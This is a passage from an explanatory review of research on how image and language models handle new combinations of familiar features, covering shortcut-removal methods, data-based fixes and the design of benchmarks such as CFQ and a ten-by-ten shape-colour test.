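These methods require choosing a value for λ, and Ahmed and colleagues searched from 0.0001 to 100,000. The example commands in their published code use 50 or 100, so the penalty can count for far more than the ordinary loss.

Developers usually choose such settings by checking accuracy on a validation set, a separate collection of images. For the results above, half of the validation images had unseen colours or scenes and half had recombined ones. The choice of λ therefore used examples of the very shift that the method was supposed to handle. Ahmed and colleagues also repeated the experiments with less helpful validation sets:

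| Validation images | Digits in colours | Objects on colours | Objects on scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen and recombined | 98.5% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Unseen only | 97.5% | 38.9% | 31.9% |
| In-distribution only | 58.2% | 2.8% | 31.9% |

The figures are the accuracy of predictive group invariance on recombined images. Validating on unseen colours or scenes preserved much of the benefit, even without recombined images. Validating on in-distribution images mostly failed because the shortcut is right for 80% of them, so this validation favours settings that leave the shortcut in place.

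The method also can't work if the shortcut has no exceptions. If every 3 in training is red and every red digit is a 3, there is no minority group to compare with the majority.

### Filling in a missing group

Giving a group more weight in training does nothing if the group has no examples. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, showed how much this matters by removing one group at a time from standard datasets. The four groups in Waterbirds combine two kinds of bird with a water or land background, and the four in CelebA combine gender with blond or non-blond hair. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the possible missing groups in the rows with three groups.

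| Dataset and training groups | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Compositional risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all four | 62.3% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Waterbirds, three | 43.0% | 42.3% | 78.7% |
| CelebA, all four | 52.0% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| CelebA, three | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% |

On Waterbirds, Group DRO lost its entire advantage over ordinary training when one group was missing, while Mahajan and colleagues' method, compositional risk minimisation, lost only about 7 points.

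Their classifier predicts the bird and the background together. Its score for each combination is a sum of one term for the bird, one for the background and a correction. The terms for a water bird on land can then come from the other three groups:

water bird on land = land bird on land − land bird on water + water bird on water

This is the same arithmetic that fills in a red square from a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. An ordinary classifier of combinations would still never choose the missing combination, because it learns to give it zero probability. Mahajan and colleagues therefore assume at test time that all combinations are equally likely, and use the training images to calculate the correction for the missing combination. When they kept the corrections learned in training instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 55.7%.

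They also proved that, when d is large, about 2c(md + d log d) randomly chosen combinations of m factors with d values each are enough to determine all the others with probability above 1 − 1/c. For six factors of ten values and c = 10, the formula gives about 1,660 combinations out of a million. The proof assumes that the factors contribute to the image in this additive way and that the classifier fits the training distribution perfectly. The method also needs labels for both the background and the bird, which many real datasets don't have.

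### Training without group labels

In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) developed a method that needs no such labels, even for choosing its settings. They first train a network on the images without any labels (self-supervised learning). They then add a simple classifier, which tends to pick up the shortcut because it can't learn anything complicated. They use its prediction b in place of the missing shortcut label.

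The main network starts from the same pretrained network and learns to predict the correct label y from

p(y | x) ∝ exp(h(x)_y + η log p(y | b))

where h(x)_y is the main network's score for label y, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. If 80% of the images that the simple classifier calls 3 really are 3s, the second term already gives 3 a large advantage on those images. The main network only has to learn what the simple classifier's answer leaves unexplained. At test time, the second term is dropped and the network uses h(x) alone.

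Tsirigotis and colleagues choose settings by averaging accuracy over every pairing of the true label with the simple classifier's answer. This gives the rare pairings, where the simple classifier is wrong, as much weight as the common ones. For recognising blond hair in CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 86.5%.

They also built a harder test, SMPI3D, from photographs of a robot arm holding an object. The object has one of six shapes and one of six colours, and the network has to name the shape. Each shape appears in only some of the colours during training, while the test set covers all 36 combinations equally.

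| Colours per shape in training | Share of combinations seen | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Method of Tsirigotis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 98.1% |

If a network got every familiar combination right and every new one wrong, its accuracy would equal the share of combinations it had seen. Ordinary training and Group DRO had accuracies close to that share in every row. The new method's accuracy was high enough that, even if it got every familiar combination right, it must have got at least 39% of the new ones right with two colours per shape, and at least 88% with five.

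Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the components separately and concluded that the improvement on SMPI3D came mostly from self-supervised pretraining. This fits the earlier finding that pretrained representations are easier to recombine. It is weaker evidence about whether removing the shortcut helps, because the simple classifier was a poor substitute for true colour labels in this test, and using the true labels made a large difference.

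SMPI3D may be harder than the digit test of Ahmed and colleagues because every colour in SMPI3D ruled out some shapes, whereas the main version of the digit training set showed every digit in ten colours that carried no information about the digit. This explains the difference better than the reason Tsirigotis and colleagues give, which is that every pairing of digit and colour occurred in training for the digit test. Their reason holds only for the version in which the minority digits took each other's colours. In the main version, the test combinations had zero probability in training, as in SMPI3D.

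### Changing the training data

Uselis and colleagues found that image networks handle new combinations better when training covers more combinations or more values. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the training data alone could be enough, without a new training method. Their model saw an image of three to ten objects and a written description with some words hidden, such as "small red rubber [?]", and had to fill in the hidden words. During training, spheres appeared in every colour, while cubes and cylinders each appeared in only some. The test used the remaining pairings of shape and colour.

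With eight colours, the model named shapes almost perfectly on familiar pairings and almost never on new ones. The researchers then tried several changes:

- **Diversity:** They increased the number of colours from 8 to 216. Accuracy on the shapes in new pairings rose by up to 89 percentage points.
- **Burstiness:** They limited each image to three colours, so that colour was less useful for telling its objects apart. Shape accuracy rose by up to 15 points, but accuracy at naming colours fell by up to 14.
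- **Latent intervention:** They shifted the hue of all the colours in an image at random. Shape accuracy again rose by up to 15 points.

Training on more images of the same kind made new pairings slightly harder. A model trained on images with 216 colours did far better than one trained on four times as many images with only eight colours.

One reason for the effect of diversity is that it changed how much colour revealed about shape. Mutual information measures this:

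I(colour; shape) = Σ p(colour, shape) log [p(colour, shape) / (p(colour) p(shape))]

This score is zero when colour and shape are independent and grows as one becomes a better clue to the other. To compare datasets, the researchers divided it by a measure of how varied the colours and shapes were. Across their datasets, the normalised score had a correlation of −0.79 with accuracy on new pairings. Accuracy tended to be lower when colour and shape were more strongly linked, as the shortcut account predicts.

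Datasets with more colours gave better results even at similar levels of mutual information, so mutual information doesn't explain everything. Del Río and colleagues considered whether a model with too many pairings to memorise is forced to learn the factors separately. If so, shrinking the model should have helped, but smaller models did worse. Another possibility is that adding colours made the test easier. The 216 colours divide the same range more finely than the eight did, so a new pairing may differ only slightly from one seen in training.

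The models that did better on new pairings also had more regular representations, with a correlation of 0.73 between regularity and accuracy. In these models, changing a cube to a cylinder moved the representation in a more consistent direction whatever the colour, as linear factorisation requires.

### Abilities the classifier doesn't use

A network may have learned what it needs for a new combination even if its final layer doesn't use it. In *Complexity Induction*, Abramov (2026) trained a small network on images of three shapes in four colours, leaving out two of the 12 combinations. Each combination had its own label, such as "red-circle". The network was more than 99% accurate on the ten combinations it was trained on but never labelled the other two correctly.

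Abramov then froze the network and trained a new final layer, a linear probe, on the same ten combinations. The probe identified the missing combinations 77.3% of the time for one choice of missing pair and 41.2% for another. Uselis and colleagues had also fitted new readouts to trained networks, but they used examples of the missing combinations to do so, whereas Abramov used none.

The labels did give the probe information about the combinations missing from its training images, because each image also gave some credit to labels that shared a word with its own. A red triangle gave some credit to "red-circle" because of the word "red", and a blue circle did so because of "circle". The probe could therefore learn that redness and roundness both count towards "red-circle", and a real red circle has both. With ordinary labels, "red-circle" would never have been the right answer for any training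 image, so the original score of zero reflects the labelling more than a failure to detect colour and shape.

This is good evidence that the network had partly separated the two factors. The separation was uneven, since the probe recognised only 10.4% of blue triangles. The experiment also used just 12 classes of simple artificial shapes and one type of network.

Rewarding final answers may similarly help language models use what they have learned. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared this kind of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a target answer token by token. Rewarding the final answer worked better on several tests of new combinations. Fu and Liu found that the supervised models overfitted to combinations common in training, while reinforcement learning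 changed how the models distributed probability among possible answers.

### Does training on noise help with recombination?

Random noise in the training data should weaken a shortcut if it mainly affects the shortcut feature, but should leave the shortcut in place if it affects every feature equally. In the earlier example with two features, the best weights were 1 for shape and 2 for colour, and swapping the colours reduced accuracy to 9%. If the training data had extra noise with a standard deviation of 3 in colour alone, the variance of colour would rise from 1 to 10, and its best weight would fall from 2 to 0.2. Accuracy on clean examples with swapped colours would then be about 72%, while accuracy on ordinary clean examples would fall from 98.7% to about 92%.

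Experiments broadly support this. The random hue changes used by del Río and colleagues altered only colour, and they helped. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) reports an experiment on images of cats and dogs in which the position of an added pattern was a clue to the animal. Moving the pattern at random during training left it in the images but made it harder for the network to use.

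Less targeted noise has given mixed results. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that adding Gaussian noise to the inputs reduced reliance on misleading features that occurred in only a few training examples. But in the language experiment described earlier, random tokens in the training data slightly lowered accuracy on new combinations. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* links this drop to less regular internal representations of words that modify other words.

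Training with false labels can help if the labels are partly right. Abramov trained some networks on extra copies of images with false labels before fitting the probe. When the false labels shared a word with the true one, the probe's accuracy on missing combinations rose from 77.3% to 91.1% in one test and from 41.2% to 61.4% in the other. With the same number of random false labels, accuracy was 61.3% and 43.4%.

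Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered by the small changes that harm it most, can make new combinations harder to handle. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial training increased models' reliance on misleading features. Models also resisted these small changes better when colour was a stronger clue to the class in both training and test data, probably because small changes can disrupt fine details more easily than they can disguise a large area of colour.

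Wiles and colleagues compared many methods and found that altering training images by hand-written rules helped when the alteration matched the factor that would shift. When the training data contained a misleading correlation, the best method was CycleGAN, which learns to convert images from one factor value to another and so can produce the pairings that are rare in that data.

A generator can also supply pairings that are missing from the training data. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* describes CoInD, a method that trains an image generator to treat factors such as gender and hair colour as independent. The generator can then produce images of blond women even though its training data contained none. Classifiers trained on its images clearly outperformed those trained with established methods for handling under-represented groups.

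## How are tests built that separate new combinations from noise?

Accuracy on shifted images can be low because the images contain new combinations, noise or unseen values, or because they are simply harder to recognise. To tell these causes apart, a test designer has to control which combinations go into training and then change one thing at a time.

### A ten-by-ten test

Suppose a model must name the shape in an image, and there are ten shapes and ten colours. The training set contains 60 of the 100 shape-colour combinations and omits the other 40. This is the grid used by Uselis and colleagues, with n = 10 and k = 6.

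One simple layout puts the colours in a random order around a circle. The first shape gets colours 1 to 6, the second gets colours 2 to 7, and so on, with colour 1 following colour 10. Each shape then appears in six colours, each colour appears on six shapes, and any two shapes share at least two colours. Without the random order, each shape might miss a whole block of similar hues, such as all the blues.

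With 500 images per cell, the training set has 30,000 images. Position, size and angle vary at random in every cell. Colour is still a weak clue to shape, because each colour rules out four shapes. A program that used only colour would be right one time in six on the training images, compared with one in ten for guessing, and would score zero on the empty cells. This misleading correlation is unavoidable with this layout, but it is far weaker than in the digit experiment, where colour indicated the correct answer in 80% of the images.

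The designer then makes five test sets from new images:

- **Seen cells:** the 60 combinations used in training.
- **Seen cells with noise:** the same combinations with random static.
- **New colour:** all ten shapes in an eleventh colour.
- **Held-out cells:** the 40 combinations missing from training.
- **Held-out cells with noise:** those 40 combinations with the same static.

The figures below are invented to show how to read the results. The second model is a control, trained on all 100 cells.

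| Test set | Trained on 60 cells | Trained on all 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Seen cells | 98% | 98% |
| Seen cells with noise | 88% | 88% |
| New colour | 90% | 91% |
| Held-out cells | 70% | 97% |
| Held-out cells with noise | 52% | 86% |

The first model's score drops by 10 percentage points with noise, 8 with a new colour and 28 with new combinations. The control scores 1 point lower on the 40 held-out cells than on the other 60, so those images are slightly harder in themselves. The missing combinations therefore account for about 27 of the 28 points.

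The model's errors can also show whether colour affects its choice of shape. Each held-out cell has nine possible wrong shapes, six of which appeared in that colour during training. If the errors were unrelated to colour, about two thirds would fall on those six. If 95% do, colour is biasing the model towards shapes it has seen in that colour.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret because whether noise does more damage to new combinations depends on the scale. Noise lowers accuracy by 10 points on seen cells and 18 points on held-out cells, so by accuracy it does more damage to new combinations. By the odds of a right answer, it does more damage on seen cells, where the odds fall nearly sevenfold, from 49:1 to about 7:1. On held-out cells they fall by only about half, from 2.3:1 to 1.1:1. Researchers should therefore publish the raw accuracies along with any claim about an interaction.

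### Are the held-out images harder in themselves?

The control model needs the same total number of training images as the main model, so it gets 300 per cell instead of 500. If it scored only 75% on the 40 held-out cells, most of the main model's failure would be due to something other than recombination, perhaps pale shapes on a pale background in those cells. Wang and colleagues used a control of this kind in their experiment with 64 robot tasks.

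A more thorough alternative is to train ten models, moving the pattern of empty cells one colour around the circle each time. Each cell is missing from four of the training sets and present in the other six, so the designer can compare accuracy on the same images with and without that cell in training. This also shows how much the result depends on the choice of empty cells. Ten training runs are practical for small networks but not for large ones.

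### How much noise is a fair amount?

A comparison at one noise level means little. A better method is to measure accuracy at several levels, as ImageNet-C does, and find the level that does as much damage as recombination. Suppose accuracy on seen cells falls like this (the figures are again invented):

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on seen cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 76% |
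| 0.4 | 61% |

The model scored 70% on held-out cells, which corresponds to a noise level of about 0.34. The designer can train a second model on images of all 100 cells with that much noise. If the second model reaches 96%, the noisy images still contain nearly all the evidence about shape, and the first model failed to use it. If it reaches only 72%, the noise may have destroyed much of the evidence, and the designer can learn little from the comparison about how well the first model generalises.

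Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, also plot accuracy against the strength of a shift. They used an image generator to make realistic pictures and moved the test set gradually away from the part of the generator's input space that supplied the training set. Their measure of intensity is

I = 1 − |training support ∩ test support| / |test support|

which is the share of the test distribution's range that lies outside the training range. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew, even when people could hardly see any change in the images. But this measure can't put noise and recombination on a common scale. Held-out cells and a new colour both have no overlap with the training images, so both would score 1, however different their effects.

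Matching the size of the change in pixel values doesn't work either, because a new colour can affect a classifier far more than random noise of the same size.

### Choosing a model without looking at the answers

Developers save several versions of a model during training and try various settings. If they choose the version that does best on the held-out cells, they have used the test to build the model. In the ten-by-ten test, they should instead choose the version that does best on extra images from the 60 seen cells.

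*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* measured the effect of this choice across thousands of training runs. Versions chosen by in-distribution accuracy scored on average 9.3 percentage points lower on new combinations than the best version from the same run, so reporting the best version would overstate performance by that much. Versions chosen by accuracy on one extra held-out combination did no better, scoring on average 10 points below the best, perhaps because accuracy on a single combination does not predict accuracy on the others well.

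The right choice of tuning data also depends on the claim being tested. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers et al., 2019) points out that tuning on examples from the test distribution measures whether an architecture can be made to generalise in one known way. Tuning on ordinary data measures how a model copes with a shift its developers didn't know about. This choice made a large difference to how well the method of Ahmed and colleagues did on recombined digits.

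### Measuring recombination in sentences

A sentence can contain many parts combined at several levels, so it doesn't fit neatly into a grid. Keysers and colleagues developed a measure for such data. They call the parts atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. A good test keeps the frequencies of atoms nearly the same in the training and test sets and makes the frequencies of compounds as different as possible.

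For example, a model might be trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The test questions pair the same words and question patterns in new ways.

To compare two sets of frequencies, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P ‖ Q) = Σ_k p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

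Here p_k is the share of item k in training and q_k is its share in the test. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two divergences are

- Atom divergence: D_A = 1 − C_0.5(training atoms ‖ test atoms)
- Compound divergence: D_C = 1 − C_0.1(training compounds ‖ test compounds)

The value α = 0.5 treats training and test alike. With α = 0.1, it matters much more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often. A small example with two possible training sets and one test set shows the effect:

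| Question type | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed …? | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Did … produce …? | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Who produced …? | 10% | 0 | 40% |
| Did … direct …? | 10% | 0 | 40% |

In every column, half the questions begin with "who" and half are about directing, so the atom divergence is zero for both training sets. The compound divergences are

- A: 1 − [2 × (0.4^0.1 × 0.1^0.9) + 2 × (0.1^0.1 × 0.4^0.9)] ≈ 1 − 0.93 = 0.07
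- B: 1 − [2 × (0.5^0.1 × 0.1^0.9)] ≈ 1 − 0.23 = 0.77

Training set A contains every type of question, so its divergence is small, even though the types that are common in A are rare in the test and vice versa. Training set B lacks two types, and its divergence is about ten times as large. If α were 0.5 for compounds as well, the divergences would be 0.20 for A and 0.55 for B. In the ten-by-ten test, the held-out cells have an atom divergence of 0 and a compound divergence of 1, the lowest and highest possible values.

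### What the CFQ splits showed

Keysers and colleagues used these measures to build Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 English questions that a model has to translate into database queries. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded the ones it used for each question. The rules are the atoms, and the compounds are the patterns in which the program applied several rules together. The researchers gave less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside a larger one, to avoid counting the same pattern twice. They also replaced names with placeholders so that the networks didn't have to learn thousands of films and people.

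To divide the data, an algorithm adds examples one at a time to the training or test set, and sometimes removes one. It looks for the highest compound divergence it can reach while atom divergence stays at or below 0.02. The resulting splits, called maximum compound divergence or MCD splits, had compound divergences of about 0.7 with roughly 96,000 training questions. Keysers and colleagues did the same for SCAN, the navigation commands used by Lake and Baroni, and trained three types of network:

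| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, MCD splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

These networks were small and trained from scratch, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models. The relationship between divergence and accuracy is of more lasting interest. When Keysers and colleagues made splits with compound divergences from zero to the maximum, accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, while differences in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that the same relationship holds for architectures designed to recombine parts.

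The measure also showed that some older tests contain hardly any new combinations. One common method ensures that no database query pattern appears in both the training and test sets. On CFQ, this method gave a compound divergence of only 0.008, because the new patterns consisted almost entirely of compounds already seen in training.

The MCD splits don't isolate recombination perfectly. On CFQ, the training queries were on average 16% to 27% shorter than the test queries, and the networks' most common error was to leave out a clause. They could have failed to recombine or failed to write longer answers. Difficulty also varied a lot between splits with nearly equal divergence, so anyone using the method should report several splits. The networks scored 29% to 37% on the first MCD split, so they must have averaged about 10% on the other two.

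Later researchers adapted the method to other tasks. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applied it to videos labelled with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes, and reached a compound divergence above 0.6 with an atom divergence below 0.02. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021) turned CFQ into a yes-or-no task, which needs wrong queries as well as right ones. Some of the wrong queries were mistakes made by trained networks, because otherwise the task became too easy. If a wrong query contains the wrong parts, a model can reject it without checking how the parts fit together.

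### Image tests with known factors

In images, the CFQ method is easiest to apply when a program or a laboratory rig has produced every combination of factors. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, used four such datasets to compare 17 ways of training a model. They made four splits, each with about 30% of the images in training:

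- **Random:** training and test images come from the same distribution.
- **Composition:** training leaves out one corner of the grid, such as all the large objects on the far right.
- **Interpolation:** training leaves out values at regular intervals within a factor's range.
- **Extrapolation:** training leaves out all values above a threshold.

The last two splits contain unseen values. The models estimated each factor as a number, and their score was R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance), which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always predicting the average. All three shifted splits caused large drops on most datasets. When Schott and colleagues gave only one factor unseen values, the models still estimated the other factors well. Their estimates of the shifted factor tended towards its average in training, so a model trained without large objects would estimate their size as medium.

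The exceptions show how a dataset can make recombination easy. On Shapes3D, a set of simple 3D scenes, models handled new combinations fairly well. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a model can read each colour from a fixed spot. Performance dropped much more on MPI3D, where a model has to find the object first. MPI3D consists of photographs of a robot arm, and Tsirigotis and colleagues built SMPI3D from it.

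Wiles and colleagues built their tests from two factors at a time, one the model has to name and one it should ignore. They separately varied how strongly the two factors were correlated in training, how rare some values were, and whether some values were missing. Their experiments covered 19 methods and more than 85,000 trained models. They added noise only to the training labels, so the results don't compare new combinations with noisy images.

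In one of their experiments, on a dataset of simple coloured shapes, every method named colours perfectly on shapes it had never seen. When the models instead had to name shapes in unseen colours, not all of the methods succeeded. Results from any test of this kind can therefore depend on which factor the model has to name, so reports should state which one it was. In the ten-by-ten test, it would be worth training a second model to name the colour.

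### How new is a new combination?

With more than two factors, a test image can be new to different degrees. A small red cube on a blue floor may differ from some training image only in its size, or it may share at most one value with any of them. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* introduces an index, c, which is the smallest number of factor values that any test image shares with its closest training image. With six factors, c = 5 means that every test image is one change away from a training image, and c = 1 means that some are five changes away. If c = 0, the test includes images made entirely of unseen values.

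The method marks the upper part of each factor's range as "high" and leaves out of training every image with more than c high values. For c = 1, for example, it leaves out images with two or more. The researchers adjust the thresholds so that about 60% of the images remain for training at each value of c. With three finely graded factors, the high part would be roughly the top 16% of each range for c = 0, the top 43% for c = 1 and the top 74% for c = 2.

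Accuracy generally rose with c. In one experiment on the robot-arm photographs, with some false labels in training, a ResNet-50 got these results:

| c | Images with every factor right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 38.1% |
| 2 | 57.8% |
| 3 | 75.2% |

Earlier studies had used different values of c without stating them, which may explain part of their disagreement about how well networks recombine features. Schott and colleagues left out only one corner, which made their test easier than one with c = 1, because the closest training image could differ from a test image in only one value.

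The index also reduces the training needed for a thorough test. To test every pair of factors separately, researchers must train a model for each pair, or 15 models for six factors. The new method covers all the pairs in one run. Its scores were 11.6 points lower on average than those from separate tests, partly because it removes 40% of the images from training instead of 10%, but the ranking of model families was broadly the same.

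Design choices can also reverse a conclusion. Schott and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet tended to improve results on the robot-arm photographs. In the pair-by-pair tests of *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, a pretrained ResNet-101 scored 16.4% on new combinations from the same dataset, while one trained from scratch scored 35.0%. The two studies used different training images, types of output and versions of ImageNet for pretraining, so it is hard to tell which difference led to the opposite results.

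### Noise as one of the parts

*Towards Systematic Robustness for Scalable Visual Recognition* (Omran and Schiele, 2022) combines the two kinds of shift differently. Its training data leave out certain combinations of object class and image attribute, such as corruption, rotation or abstract depiction. For example, a model might see noisy dogs and clean cats in training, then noisy cats in the test. This is a systematic shift by the definitions used here, because the model saw both noise and cats in training.

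Omran and Schiele argue that robustness should carry over between familiar classes, since developers can't collect noisy examples of everything. They applied the alterations by computer, which let them use large sets of natural images. They concluded that these shifts are perhaps harder than earlier results suggested. A related abstract, *Are We Viewing the Problem of Robust Generalisation through the Appropriate Lens?*, argues for judging models by how they behave instead of focusing on the statistics of training and test data.

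This design answers a different question from the fifth set in the ten-by-ten test, where the model has never seen noise at all.

### Unusual photographs

In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) looked for unusual combinations in existing photographs. They used COCO-Stuff, a collection in which people have labelled objects and backgrounds such as grass and sky, and trained models to detect each of 171 categories.

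The first method counts something as an object's context if it often appears with the object and usually takes up more of the picture. Roads are a context for cars, and grass is a context for cows. A cow without any of its usual contexts is a "hard positive", and a field of grass without a cow is a "hard negative". The second method turns each image's five captions into a list of numbers and measures how similar this list is to the average for training images that contain the object.

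The two methods select different images. For example, the first selected a picture taken inside an aeroplane because no sky was visible, while the second selected a picture of an unusual scene with sky. Under both methods, models did worse on the hard examples in nearly all the categories.

These photographs are more realistic than coloured shapes, but nobody controlled what else changed with the context. The inside of an aeroplane looks nothing like the outside, so a model could fail on it even if it ignored the sky. Most of the combinations are also rare in training rather than absent. For the final benchmark, Madras and Zemel kept the 12 categories with the largest difference in error between hard and ordinary examples, so the benchmark's average overstates the problem for a typical category. They also removed categories with fewer than 50 hard positives or fewer than 50 hard negatives.

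### Tests with no answer in the training data

A test of recombination is unfair if the training data don't determine the right answer, as when each shape appears in only one colour. Critics have raised a similar objection to the "jump" test in SCAN.

The zero in the table of c values is another example. At c = 0, the models had to choose labels in the test for some factor values that never appeared in training. Nothing in training leads a classifier to choose a label that was never correct. On one dataset of simple shapes, all 18 models scored exactly zero at c = 0, a result that reflects the design of the test more than the ability of the models. Schott and colleagues avoided this problem by having models predict numbers, because a model could in principle continue a scale beyond the sizes it had seen. In the ten-by-ten test, the new colour is fair because the model only has to name the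 shape.

Designers can check whether a test is solvable before attributing a failure to the model. Schott and colleagues gave a small network the true factors, already separated but in a different order and with some signs reversed. It generalised almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99, so the difficulty lay in extracting the factors from the images, not in reordering them or correcting their signs. This check doesn't prove that the training images alone are enough to identify the factors.

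A fair test must also accept every correct answer, as TranSGrid does.

### Models trained on much of the web

The ten-by-ten test requires the designer to know which cells are empty. A model pretrained on billions of images or documents may have seen a "held-out" red square thousands of times. The questions and images in published tests may also end up in later training data. CFQ has been public since 2019, and the photographs used by Madras and Zemel come from one of the best-known public image collections.

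Researchers can avoid the problem by training their own models, as Kempf and colleagues did with CLIP, or by inventing new material, as Sathi and Tiwari did. Invented material can still resemble something familiar, and results from it may not carry over to ordinary subjects. Researchers can also search the training captions, as Uselis and colleagues did, but this misses anything the captions don't mention.

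If none of this is possible, the ten-by-ten test can still show what further training does. A researcher can train copies of a pretrained model on different sets of 60 cells, then compare accuracy on each cell between the copies trained with it and the copies trained without it. A large gap means the model depends on having the exact combination in this later training. A small gap is ambiguous, because the model may be good at recombination or the missing combinations may have been in its pretraining data.

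### What an average can hide

A single score can combine near-perfect results with complete failure. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* reports these results for one image network, ConvNeXt-base, when it had to name two factors at a time:

| Dataset | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Shapes3D (simple 3D scenes) | 93.8% |
| I-RAVEN (flat shapes from puzzles) | 68.8% |
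| Cars3D (models of cars) | 51.9% |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 39.7% |
| dSprites (black-and-white shapes) | 0.0% |

The average is about 51%. On dSprites, the researchers tested only the difficult pair of shape and size. A design with a separate network for each factor scored 84.3% on that pair, so the task was possible despite the zero. Adding more easy pairs, such as floor colour and wall colour, would have raised the ConvNeXt's average without improving its performance on the hard pair.

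Results also depend on the scoring rule. These scores count an image as correct only if the model gets every factor right. If a model names each of six factors correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it scores only 53% under this rule, but would score 90% if the study averaged over factors.

Average scores can also hide the side effects of a fix. *ImageNet X Understanding Model Mistakes with Factor of Variation Annotations* labelled the ImageNet validation photographs for 16 factors, such as pose, background and lighting, and examined 2,200 models. Randomly altering colours during training made models more robust to changes in colour and brightness but less robust in other respects.

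For the ten-by-ten test, the simplest safeguard is to publish the accuracy for every cell. A score of 70% on the 40 held-out cells could mean that the model gets about 70% right in each cell, or that it is perfect in 28 and always wrong in the other 12.
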